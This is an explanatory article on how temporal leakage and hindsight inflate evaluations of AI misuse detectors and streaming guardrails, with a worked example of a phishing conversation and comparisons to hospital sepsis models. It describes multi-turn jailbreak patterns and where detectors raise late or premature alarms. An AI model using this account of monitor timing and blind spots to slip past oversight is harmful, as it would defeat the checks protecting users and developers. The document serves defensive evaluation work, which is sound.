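# Temporal leakage and hindsight in evaluating deployed misuse detectors

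## What does it mean for a detector's test to use the future?

A misuse detector is a program that monitors an AI system's traffic for signs that someone is using the system to do harm, such as writing malware or running a fraud. It may be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless), a probe (a much smaller model that takes the AI system's internal activations as input) or a general language model instructed to act as a monitor. The detector scores what it has received so far and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Developers mostly test detectors on recorded traffic, when the outcome of each conversation may already be on file. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the moment of decision gets into the test and makes the detector look better than it was.

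### Where detectors act

The earliest place a detector can act is the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe scores activations that the model already computes while reading the prompt, so Google can intervene on a high score before the model starts answering. None of the answer exists at that decision time, which is when the detector must determine whether to alert.

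*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic classifiers that also check the reply while the model writes it. They check the prompt first, then each batch of tokens (word fragments) as the model produces it. One reply therefore has many decision times, and at each of them the classifier has only the prompt and the unfinished reply. A single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

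Some misuse is visible only over a whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the wider conversation can. OpenAI also has a safeguard called "safety context" that combines signals across conversations.

The last decision is about the account. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models, says that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning e-mail, and it loses access if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. This decision can use a week of requests, but it comes too late to block the first harmful answer. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which decision it applies to, because a detector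 that does well with a week of traffic may be useless when it has to decide at the prompt.

### Event time, decision time, label time

An invented conversation illustrates the timing. It has eight turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. In turns 1 to 4 the user asks what payroll notices usually look like, when employees tend to open them and how bulk mailing works, then asks for a friendly reminder to confirm bank details. An honest payroll clerk might ask for all of this. At turn 5 the user wants the reminder to look as if it came from a payroll company the user does not work for, with a link to a page that collects passwords. This is the onset, the first moment at which the prefix (the conversation so far) holds enough evidence to justify an alarm. At turn 6 the user and model adjust the wording to get past spam filters. By the end of turn 7 the model has supplied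 the finished message and the text of the false login page, so the harmful help is complete. At turn 8 the user mentions that the first passwords have come in. Thirty days later a reviewer follows up a complaint, reads all eight turns and labels the conversation as misuse.

Event time is when something happened, such as when the message at turn 6 was sent. Decision time is when the detector makes a decision, which happens at least once in every turn. Label time is when it becomes known whether the conversation was misuse, which here is day 30. For the month in between, the conversation is in the logs without a label, so anyone who trains a detector in that month can't use its label.

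*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a study of money-laundering detection on simulated bank payments, gives each payment one timestamp and the investigator's verdict another. Each portion of the data includes a verdict only if the investigator reached it before that portion's cutoff date.

### The rule

For any piece of information r, let a(r) be the moment at which it became available to the detector or to the people building it. A test is valid for decision time t if the score has the form

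s(t) = f(x(t)), where x(t) depends only on records r with a(r) ≤ t,

and if the model f, its preprocessing, the threshold τ and the choice of f over its rivals also rest only on data and labels with a(r) ≤ t. The detector raises an alarm when s(t) > τ. In practice a team freezes f and τ on some release date before t, and for those two the release date is the real limit.

People tend to remember the condition on the input and forget the rest. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) works out the input condition carefully for systems that warn early in an online course that a student is likely to fail or withdraw. Its protocol cuts off every table of records at day t before joining or adding up anything. The order matters because if a programmer totals a student's clicks over the whole course and then files the total under day 14, it includes clicks from later weeks,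 even though no record in the day-14 file has a later date.

Lê and colleagues also measured what happens without the rule. On 32,593 student records, a model making its prediction on day 7 reached an AUROC of 0.715 (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When later records were included, the same type of model reached 0.967, and later assessment records alone gave 0.962. This is probably near the worst case, because they built the leaky versions on purpose and grades are very close to the outcome the model was meant to predict.

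Even their strict version can let in information from the future. The data record when a student handed in work but not when the grade came out. The protocol excludes such grades unless the researchers state an assumption about when the grades became visible, and for this dataset they assumed that a grade was visible as soon as the student handed in the work. This is why the rule above is based on when information became available, not when the event happened. They also divided students into training and test groups at random, so the model that issues a day-7 warning may have learned from the final results of classmates in the same course, which nobody has on day 7. Lê and colleagues leave more realistic splits to future work.

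Part of the rule can be checked automatically. Abolfadl replaced all events at or after time t with different ones and checked that no input computed for an earlier moment changed. This check and a comparison of the offline and live versions of each input revealed three defects that code review had missed. One let in payments from the same millisecond as the payment being assessed. Abolfadl states that all three would have inflated the reported performance, but does not say by how much.

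### Origins and neighbouring terms

The idea goes back to Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), who define leakage in *Leakage in data mining* as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. For prediction tasks, the "no time machine" requirement rules out using any information from after the prediction to make it. Their remedy is disciplined data management followed by what they call a learn-predict separation, which keeps the data a model learns from apart from the data it has to predict.

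Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, later collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields and sorted the errors into eight types. They use "temporal leakage" only for cases in which the test data contain material older than the training data, so that the model has learned from data later than some of its test cases. They class inputs that nobody could have had at the time as illegitimate features, and preprocessing fitted on training and test data together as a third type. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents diagnostic software for the statistical language R, instead groups random splits, future variables and preprocessing fitted on later data together as look-ahead leakage.

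The wide sense is the useful one for misuse detectors, because all these errors break the same rule and inflate the detector's measured performance in the same way. One problem does not fit well into Kapoor and Narayanan's classification. A reviewer's label from day 30 may be a poor proxy for what the evidence supported at turn 3. Their closest entry is an outcome variable that is a poor proxy for the thing under study, but they list it under data quality, outside the eight types of leakage.

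### Leakage and hindsight

Suppose the reviewer on day 30 sees only turns 1 to 4 and has to say whether an alarm was due. The timestamps are in order, since nothing shown dates from after turn 4. But the reviewer has heard about the stolen passwords, so the question about when employees open their mail now looks sinister. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A timestamp check can often find temporal leakage, because the fault is in the data, but no filter on the records will remove hindsight from the assessor's judgement. The assessor has to be kept from learning the outcome. A language model used as the reviewer has the same problem if its instructions mention how the case ended.

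Hindsight also affects the people who build the detector. A team that has read about last spring's phishing wave will think of inputs that would have helped the detector catch it. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) treats this kind of hindsight as a grey area, because builders should use what they know about the field, but that knowledge may not carry over to the future, and the model then performs worse than expected once it is live.

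*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, separates feature leakage, where a model receives inputs unavailable at decision time, from parametric leakage, where the benchmark data are already in its weights. If a detector is built on a language model whose training data run past the date of a phishing campaign, the model may have been trained on public reports about that campaign, and cutting off the test records at the right moment doesn't remove that information from its weights.

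### Counting alarms

How much a leak matters depends on the measure, and above all on how rare misuse is. The following counts are invented.

| | Misuse | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 20 | 999,000 | 999,020 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

Recall is the share of misuse cases that trigger an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that trigger one, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are misuse, here 80 of 1,080, or about 7%. Precision is low because the base rate of misuse is only about one conversation in 10,000, so even a 0.1% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. On a test set with 1,000 conversations of each kind, the same detector would raise 800 true alarms and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. If leakage had hidden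 that the real false positive rate was 0.3%, the detector would raise 3,000 false alarms on live traffic, and precision would fall below 3%.

A rate of 0.1% is a realistic setting. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse that share of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic during a month of silent deployment, in which alarms were recorded but not acted on. This flag rate is the total of the table's top row divided by all traffic. The flag rate alone is not enough to calculate recall or how much of the flagged traffic was misuse.

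AUROC is the probability that a random misuse case scores above a random benign one. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models but a weak guide to how a deployed detector will perform. Abolfadl gives an example with a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which also sums over all thresholds. Adding information about the network of payments nearly tripled that area, from 0.0053 to 0.0144, but with a limit of 200 alerts a day, recall fell from 0.909 to 0.795. The model with the better ranking therefore did worse at the setting the bank would have used, although the difference was only five cases, with 35 caught instead of 40 out of the 44 confirmed in the test period.

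### Where the future can get in

In the phishing conversation, a test could break the rule at any of these points:

- The text. The tester scores the detector's decision at turn 5 on a transcript that includes turn 8, where the user mentions the passwords.
- Fields attached to the text. The exported record shows that the account was later closed, or simply that the conversation ran to eight turns.
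- Preprocessing. Someone fits the scaling or the grouping of topics on the whole year's traffic, including the months after the conversation.
- Training labels. A detector supposedly in service on day 10 has learned from the verdict of day 30.
- Scoring labels. The verdict on the whole conversation becomes the right answer for turns 1 to 4 as well, or the reviewer applies a usage policy that the developer wrote after the conversation took place.
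- The split. A random division puts next month's messages from the same campaign into the training data. It also hides drift, the change over time in traffic and in forms of misuse.
- The threshold. The tester picks the value of τ that works best on the test traffic itself.
- The choice of model. The team tries several detectors on the test traffic and reports the winner. In a milder case, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers by their results on the test set, though for the best pair equal weights did nearly as well.
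- The selection of cases. The test set contains only misuse that somebody eventually discovered, so the conversations that escaped every check count as benign or do not appear at all.
- The weights of the underlying model, if its training data include later reports of the campaign.
- The assessor, who places the onset at turn 2 because the ending is known.

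## What goes wrong when a label for the whole conversation is used to score turn-by-turn decisions?

Most test sets for multi-turn misuse have one label per conversation. This is the easiest label to collect, since a reviewer reads the finished record once and decides whether it was misuse. But a live detector decides at every turn, and one label can't be used to tell which of those decisions were right. Using it to score each turn causes three separate problems, all of which can occur in the eight-turn payroll conversation.

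The first mistake is to give the detector the finished conversation, including the stolen passwords. A correct verdict on the full conversation is no evidence that the detector would have raised an alarm at turn 5.

A tester may instead cut the input correctly at each turn but copy the conversation's final label to every turn. Turns 1 to 4 then count as misuse even though they are benign. A perfect detector, which raises an alarm at every turn from the onset of misuse at turn 5, flags only four of the eight turns labeled as misuse, a recall of 50%. A crude detector that raises an alarm whenever someone mentions payroll has a recall of 100%. Its false alarms would be counted only in benign conversations about payroll, and the test set may contain few of those.

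The last fault is that testers usually count a conversation as caught if the detector raised an alarm anywhere in it. An alarm at turn 8 therefore counts as much as one at turn 5, even though the model has already supplied the false login page by the end of turn 7.

### A detector that receives the whole conversation

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the security company Zscaler. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules over several messages.

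The detector first uses a small language model to encode each message separately. A second network then combines the encoded messages, with every message attending to every other one, so the result for message 3 depends partly on message 8. A causal mask would prevent this by blocking attention to later messages, but Hu and colleagues leave it out because the classifier can observe the full conversation in their setting.

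The test set had 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks (its recall), with a precision of 95.9% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.9394. The strongest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, had an F1 of 0.8691, with a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%.

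Hu and colleagues do define a live version. The risk after message t is

p(t) = Pr(the conversation is a jailbreak | its first t messages),

and the alarm time is the first t at which p(t) reaches the threshold. But they call both of these optional and report no results on prefixes, either in the main text or in the appendix. All their scores come from one decision per conversation, which the detector makes after the last user message.

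Anyone who wants turn-by-turn figures therefore has to run the detector again on each prefix. The network has a second output that can score every message in a single pass over the full conversation, but without a causal mask, the score for message 3 would already contain information from message 8. Hu and colleagues also gave this output no weight in training. Running the detector on each prefix removes the leak, and the extra computation should be manageable because the first stage encodes each message separately and a tester can reuse those encodings. It is unclear how well the detector would do on prefixes, because its training examples were complete conversations and included no attacks cut off while they still looked innocent.

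The paper's criterion for early detection also has a gap, because it doesn't account for when the misuse begins. Hu and colleagues call a detector better if it is accurate and raises its alarms on jailbreaks as early as possible. The ideal alarm would therefore come at the first message, before the user has asked for anything wrong.

The headline figure does show something useful, because the detector decides before the model's last reply and so, in some conversations, makes the same decision as a live detector. In 469 of the jailbreaks, a harmless discussion ends with a user message that demands the material in a harmful form, so the single decision comes at the right moment. In another 729, one adversarial message appears at a random late position in an otherwise harmless conversation. These two groups make up a fifth of the jailbreaks, and copying the conversation's label back to their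 earlier turns would mark long stretches of harmless talk as misuse. Hu and colleagues don't break recall down by type of attack, so readers can't tell how well the detector did on the 469.

When Hu and colleagues replaced the second stage with a plain average of the encoded messages, recall fell to 75.6%, which is good evidence that much of the signal is in the relations between messages. The detector's F1 of 0.94 is a reasonable estimate of how well it sorts completed conversations of this mix, but it doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the detector would stop in time, and the paper contains no estimate of that.

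Researchers often score AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, in the same way. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) train a guardrail (a model that screens what goes into or comes out of another model) on prompts, replies, conversations and records of agents at work. Every record gets one label, safe or unsafe. The classifier takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the record, so the outcome of the last step can contribute to the verdict. On ATBench, a collection of long agent runs, the guardrail reached an F1 of 66.4 out of 100, up from 9.8 for the model they started from. This is a large gain in recognising runs that went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the guardrail would have detected the problem before the harmful step. The timing matters a great deal for agents because they can't take back a confidential file after sending it out.

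### Detectors that judge an unfinished answer

Streaming guardrails check an answer while the model writes it, so they receive only a prefix. Developers need labels for prefixes to train them, but the public datasets mostly have labels for whole answers.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a way to turn a label for a whole answer into labels for its tokens. For each token in an unsafe answer, the team has several language models continue the text up to that token. A version of Qwen3Guard that judges finished text then rates the continuations. If at least 85% are rated unsafe or "controversial", the token fails the first check. This check alone would overstate the risk, because language models sometimes drift into harmful content whatever the prefix was. So a second model judges only the prefix and is told not to guess what comes next. The first token that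 fails both checks is the boundary. Tokens before it are labelled safe, and the boundary token and everything after it get the label of the whole answer.

The team estimates that streaming lowers F1 by about two points on average. On English answers, for example, the largest streaming model averaged 81.1 and its full-text counterpart 83.9. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of how much performance is lost by deciding before seeing the ending, although the two versions also differ in design.

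*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes its token labels from the largest streaming Qwen3Guard model, so any mistakes in that model's boundaries carry over into its data. It adds a second check against false alarms. When the first detector flags a token, a verifier predicts the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole and classifies it separately. The system blocks the answer only if both classify it as unsafe.

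To build training examples for the verifier, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the continuation from the prefix. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each prediction with the actual continuation and discarded poor matches. GPT-4o was then given the correct label and wrote the safety reasoning. In tests on sensitive but harmless requests to GPT-4o, the refusal rate was 7.2% with the verifier and 28.7% without it.

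### Why a detector may learn from the future

Training the verifier on examples whose makers knew how each answer ended isn't temporal leakage, as long as the endings belong to old answers. A weather forecaster also learns from old charts and the weather that followed them. In training, the developer pairs the prefix of an old answer with that answer's ending, and both existed before the detector went into service. At decision time, the input is the prefix of a new answer, whose ending doesn't exist yet. In the test by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the input could contain later messages and earlier harmful replies from the conversation being tested.

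Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, build a whole detector, StreamGuard, on learning from possible futures. Their training target for a prefix is

V(prefix) = the average harmfulness of its likely completions.

They estimate each prefix's value from 16 completions, four from each of four language models, and train the detector to predict the average from the prefix alone. An answer that has just begun to explain how to build a bomb gets a high value even though it contains nothing dangerous yet. They reject the simpler method of copying the final label to every earlier prefix because it would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer.

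Copied labels do less harm in training than in scoring. With the usual loss function and enough data, a model trained on them learns what share of the answers that begin in a given way end badly. For "The", this is close to the share of all answers that are unsafe, so a detector with a sensible threshold doesn't flag it. The 16 completions give a less noisy estimate of much the same quantity. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic trained the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers on final labels in this way. In scoring, however, the copied labels are not averaged, so every unflagged "The" in an unsafe answer counts as a miss.

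### Scoring each prefix

To fix this, the tester first replays the conversation in order, giving the detector at each turn only what had arrived by then. Annotators separately mark the onset of the misuse and the moment the harm was done, which in the payroll conversation is the reply at turn 7. The tester then compares the detector's first alarm with both marks. Only the first alarm counts, because a live system would have acted on it and the rest of the conversation might never have happened.

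The table below applies the different rules to four imaginary detectors on the payroll conversation. Each goes on raising alarms once it has started.

| First alarm | Any alarm counts | Per-turn recall with copied label | First alarm against onset and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Caught | 100% | Premature |
| Turn 5 | Caught | 50% | On time |
| Turn 8 | Caught | 12.5% | Late |
| None | Missed | 0% | Missed |

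Kavumba and colleagues recorded first alarms on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the answer becomes unsafe. Their largest model raised an alarm at some point in 95.1% of the answers, and by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6%. Late alarms therefore added only 2.5 percentage points, but this test set leaves little room for them to add more, because in 91% of the answers the marked sentence is the first one, with no safe text before it.

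All 813 answers are unsafe, and any alarm before the end of the marked sentence counts as on time, so a detector that fired at the first word of every answer would score 100%. Kavumba and colleagues guard against this with a separate set of benign answers, on which the same model had a false positive rate of 4.5%. When they trained a more sensitive version, using the worst of the 16 completions instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1% and false positives to 6.8%.

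In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for premature alarms. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 answers, and two streaming detectors trained on token labels, including Qwen3Guard's, tended to fire before it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to keywords, but the alarms could also be good predictions of the kind that Kavumba and colleagues train for. To distinguish these explanations, a tester also needs benign answers that open in the same way as the unsafe ones.

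In multi-turn conversations, a detector's overall score can be a poor guide to how early it raises the alarm. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, tested five guardrails that judge each turn separately, using three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks. F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, which would suggest mediocre but useful detection. Yet in every case the alarm came, on average, between 0.07 and 0.89 turns after the model's first harmful answer. In one collection, WildGuard had the highest F1, 0.71, but was about half a turn late, while SelfDefend, with an F1 of 0.62, was almost on time. Someone choosing by F1 would have taken one of the slower guardrails.

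### What repeated decisions cost

A detector that decides at every turn also has more chances to be wrong about a benign user. If the false positive rate is p per turn and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a benign conversation of n turns is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.1% and n = 20, this gives 1 − 0.999^20 = 1.98%. In a million benign conversations of that length, the detector would raise a false alarm in about 19,800 instead of 1,000. If it still caught only 80 cases of misuse, precision would fall from about 7% to 0.4%.

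Errors within one conversation are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses will probably mention them again, and a detector that is wrong about one of these messages is likely to be wrong about the next. If all the false alarms fell in the same few conversations, the rate per conversation would stay at the per-turn rate of 0.1%. So the true rate for 20 turns is between 0.1% and 2%, and a tester can only find it by replaying benign conversations. The rate per turn would have to be 0.005% to guarantee 0.1% per conversation whatever the pattern of errors.

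Hu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.8% for one decision per conversation. Conversations in their benchmark average about nine messages, roughly five of them from the user. If the rate were 2.8% at each of the five user messages, between 2.8% and 14% of benign conversations would trigger at least one alarm.

Streaming guardrails make far more decisions. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, 39% of benign 500-token answers would set off an alarm. This is presumably why the Qwen team counts an answer as flagged only when the detector judges two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial. The rule helps less than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context.

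Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, chose thresholds on complete prompts, kept them fixed while replaying conversations turn by turn, and counted a conversation as blocked if any turn set off an alarm. Their detector classified more conversations correctly when it scored everything the user had written so far than when it scored each turn by itself. Scoring turn by turn gives a detector repeated chances to raise a false alarm, so a tester who reuses a threshold chosen for a single decision on a complete prompt needs to measure the false positive rate per conversation again.

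### How far can annotators agree on onset?

All of this depends on someone marking the onset, and people often disagree about where it is. The Qwen team found low agreement when annotators marked single tokens, so it asked them for the earliest unsafe sentence instead. It still had to remove an unreported number of answers with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary answers (which Kavumba and colleagues later used) and 569 that include the model's reasoning before the answer. In about 86% of the ordinary answers, the first token the detector flagged fell in the marked sentence. Fang and colleagues picked their 300 answers because the unsafe passages were easy to locate.

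Both sets therefore leave out the cases where onset is hardest to place, and the timing results may not carry over to them. These cases probably include slow multi-turn attacks. In the training data of Hu and colleagues, nearly 5,000 jailbreaks begin on a harmless topic and move towards a harmful request over 6 to 34 messages, and the researchers say the transition point is difficult to identify. In another group, the user splits a harmful goal into questions that are each innocuous, so the evidence of harm builds up over several messages.

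Yan and colleagues avoid the disagreement by instead marking the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. This method is easy to repeat on a large scale and is the right way to mark when harm occurs, but it can't replace marking the onset, which may come several turns earlier. In the payroll conversation the gap is two turns, and a detector that intervened during them would have stopped the attack before the model finished the login page.

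Some of the disagreement between annotators arises because they haven't been told what the alarm does, which determines how much evidence it needs. Turn 4 of the payroll conversation, where the user wants a reminder to confirm bank details, may justify a closer look by a second model but would hardly justify closing the account. Two annotators with different responses in mind will mark different turns and both be right, so the instructions should name the response. Annotators should also see the conversation one turn at a time, so that they judge turn 4 without having read turn 8.

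Where annotators still disagree about the onset turn, a tester can store a range instead of dropping the case. If one annotator marks turn 4 and another marks turn 5, an alarm at either turn is acceptable, one at turn 2 is too early, and one at turn 8 is too late. Many alarms fall clearly outside the range, so testers can score them without settling the exact turn. The width of the ranges is also worth reporting, because it limits how finely two detectors can be compared on timing.

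### When the whole conversation is the right unit

Scoring whole conversations is correct when the decision is made after the conversation ends. A developer that searches last month's logs for accounts to suspend, or chooses which finished conversations a human reviewer should read, can use every turn. A detector like Hu and colleagues' suits this work and should be scored on one verdict per conversation. It could even use the model's last reply, which they leave out. The same holds for Pham and colleagues' guardrail when a company uses it to audit completed agent runs.

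Such enforcement can still prevent the next harm if the user comes back. When testing it, the decision time is the moment of the review. A user can reopen a conversation days later, so a nightly review may cover only part of it. A tester who gives the detector the record from a month later may include turns the review could not have seen, which repeats the original mistake on a longer timescale. Hospitals face a similar choice when they score a warning system per stay or per prediction.

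Many developers will want one detector for both jobs. They can report two sets of figures from the same conversations, one for the verdict at the time of review and one for the first alarm in a replay, each with its own threshold and false positive rate.

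## How do traces of the eventual discovery get into the test data?

A tester can cut every conversation at the right turn and still give the detector signs of how it ended. By the time anyone builds a test set, people have usually suspected the misuse, investigated it and acted on it. Their work adds entries to the records and determines which records the tester has and where each one stops.

Most measurements of the effect come from medicine, where records often give separate times for a doctor's first suspicion, the treatment and the diagnosis. Much of the argument about AI misuse detectors is still inferred from these results, and only a few parts rest on measurements in AI systems.

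### Codes that staff finalise after discharge

American hospitals bill insurers using diagnostic codes, which staff finalise only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three standard models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. The data covered 422,534 admissions to one Boston hospital, 2.0% of which ended in death. The models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used the same data with many more inputs. They did so well because the codes with the largest weights include cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

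Ramadan and colleagues divided the admissions by date and kept patients from the training data out of the test data. Both are sensible precautions, but neither prevents this leakage, because each test record still includes information about how the admission ended. Deleting the most obviously revealing codes wouldn't be enough either. For one model, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most useful code. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

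They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on this database or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those (40%) used diagnostic codes from that stay as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review doesn't measure how much the codes improved each study's results. A model that already uses good data on vital signs may gain less from the codes than the 0.97 suggests.

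The closest counterpart in AI misuse data is probably an account's current status. If an engineer joins the accounts table to the messages table after the review on day 30, the row for turn 3 of the payroll conversation will already list the account as closed for phishing. A likely counterpart to the corneal injury is a field, such as the language of the conversation, if only reviewers fill it in. Any value in that field then shows that someone reviewed the conversation.

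Free-text notes are harder to clean. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a discussion of AI in critical care, points out that notes about comfort care or family meetings follow from a decision the doctors have already made, so a model that detects such language hasn't predicted the death. It recommends checking that every note predates the prediction, and also reporting results without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, though excluding those hours may also remove the most useful warning signs. A reviewer's notes on a suspicious account would need the same treatment.

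### Entries that record a suspicion

Some traces were already in the record at decision time, so a timestamp check will not remove them. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and treatment works best early. The model's first version computed a risk score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection.

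Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined a sepsis prediction model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each stay's highest score up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first sign that clinicians had recognised the problem, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

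| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from removing scores that the model computed after the patient had sepsis. The further fall to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, comes from removing scores computed after staff suspected sepsis. Those scores used information that was available at the time, such as an antibiotic order placed an hour earlier. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates these two problems. A model can pass every leakage check and still be of little use before staff recognise the illness, because its input partly reflects their suspicion.

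The doctors' orders do not account for the whole second drop. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. With the same change of cutoff, its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. Less information is available early in a stay. At the first sign of recognition, the median sepsis patient had 22 orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met.

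Using each patient's highest score probably affects the AUROC as well. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the scores of patients without sepsis run to discharge, they have many more chances to reach a high value, which lowers the AUROC. When scores from the whole stay are counted, sepsis patients have more chances, because they stayed for a median of 268 hours. This inference from the study's design suggests that 0.87 is somewhat too high and 0.62 somewhat too low as measures of how well the scores separate the two groups. The recall figures don't have this problem, since they involve only sepsis patients. Recall was poor at the hospital's alarm threshold, where the model flagged one sepsis patient in five before the clinicians had acted.

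### A better result for the second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using scores the model had produced in live service. They counted only scores that came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

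| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The same, before clinical recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUROC per prediction (sepsis within 4 hours) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision per prediction (sepsis within 4 hours) | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Threshold giving 60% recall per encounter | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

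Moving the cutoff to the first sign of clinical recognition lowered the new version's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. At all four sites, the new version also did better than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. So a detector can be largely free of the dependence that Kamran and colleagues found using the same test.

Comparing 0.47 directly with 0.80 to 0.90 would exaggerate the improvement. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easy negatives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much easy negatives matter. It tested the second version on 198,494 encounters and found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Easy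 negatives can also inflate results on AI traffic if the benign half of a test set consists mostly of requests for recipes and holiday plans.

The label can also depend on the model it is used to test. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. And since the model was already sending alerts, an alert could have led a doctor to place the orders that later made the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but note that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version of the model arrived and that the sites had used the old version's alerts before.

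Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the model silently, so no doctor received its scores. With the same definition of sepsis, they found no loss of AUROC when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The latter tends to rise when cases make up a larger share of the data, so the filter probably changed the mix of patients. It may have left mainly patients who got a lactate test, who would be sicker on average and harder to tell apart. The result calls for some caution about the second version, but it isn't clear evidence that the model depends on lactate orders.

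The rows for encounters and predictions define success differently. An encounter counts as a success if at least one alarm came before sepsis, even days ahead. For predictions, Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score above the threshold. By that standard, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alarms to find one case. Both sets of figures are correct, but the figures for predictions are closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift, and a moderator who handles a misuse detector's alarms one message at a time is in a similar position.

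Wong and colleagues chose the thresholds in the last row separately for each site, by finding the score that gave 60% recall on that site's study data. Choosing a threshold on the test data is itself a problem. Because they fixed recall at 60%, the finding is how much the thresholds differed between sites. A score of 20 would have set off an alarm in Michigan but was well below the threshold at the other three sites. A developer that runs one misuse detector on several products should probably expect similar differences between them.

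### Flags, reports and refusals in AI traffic

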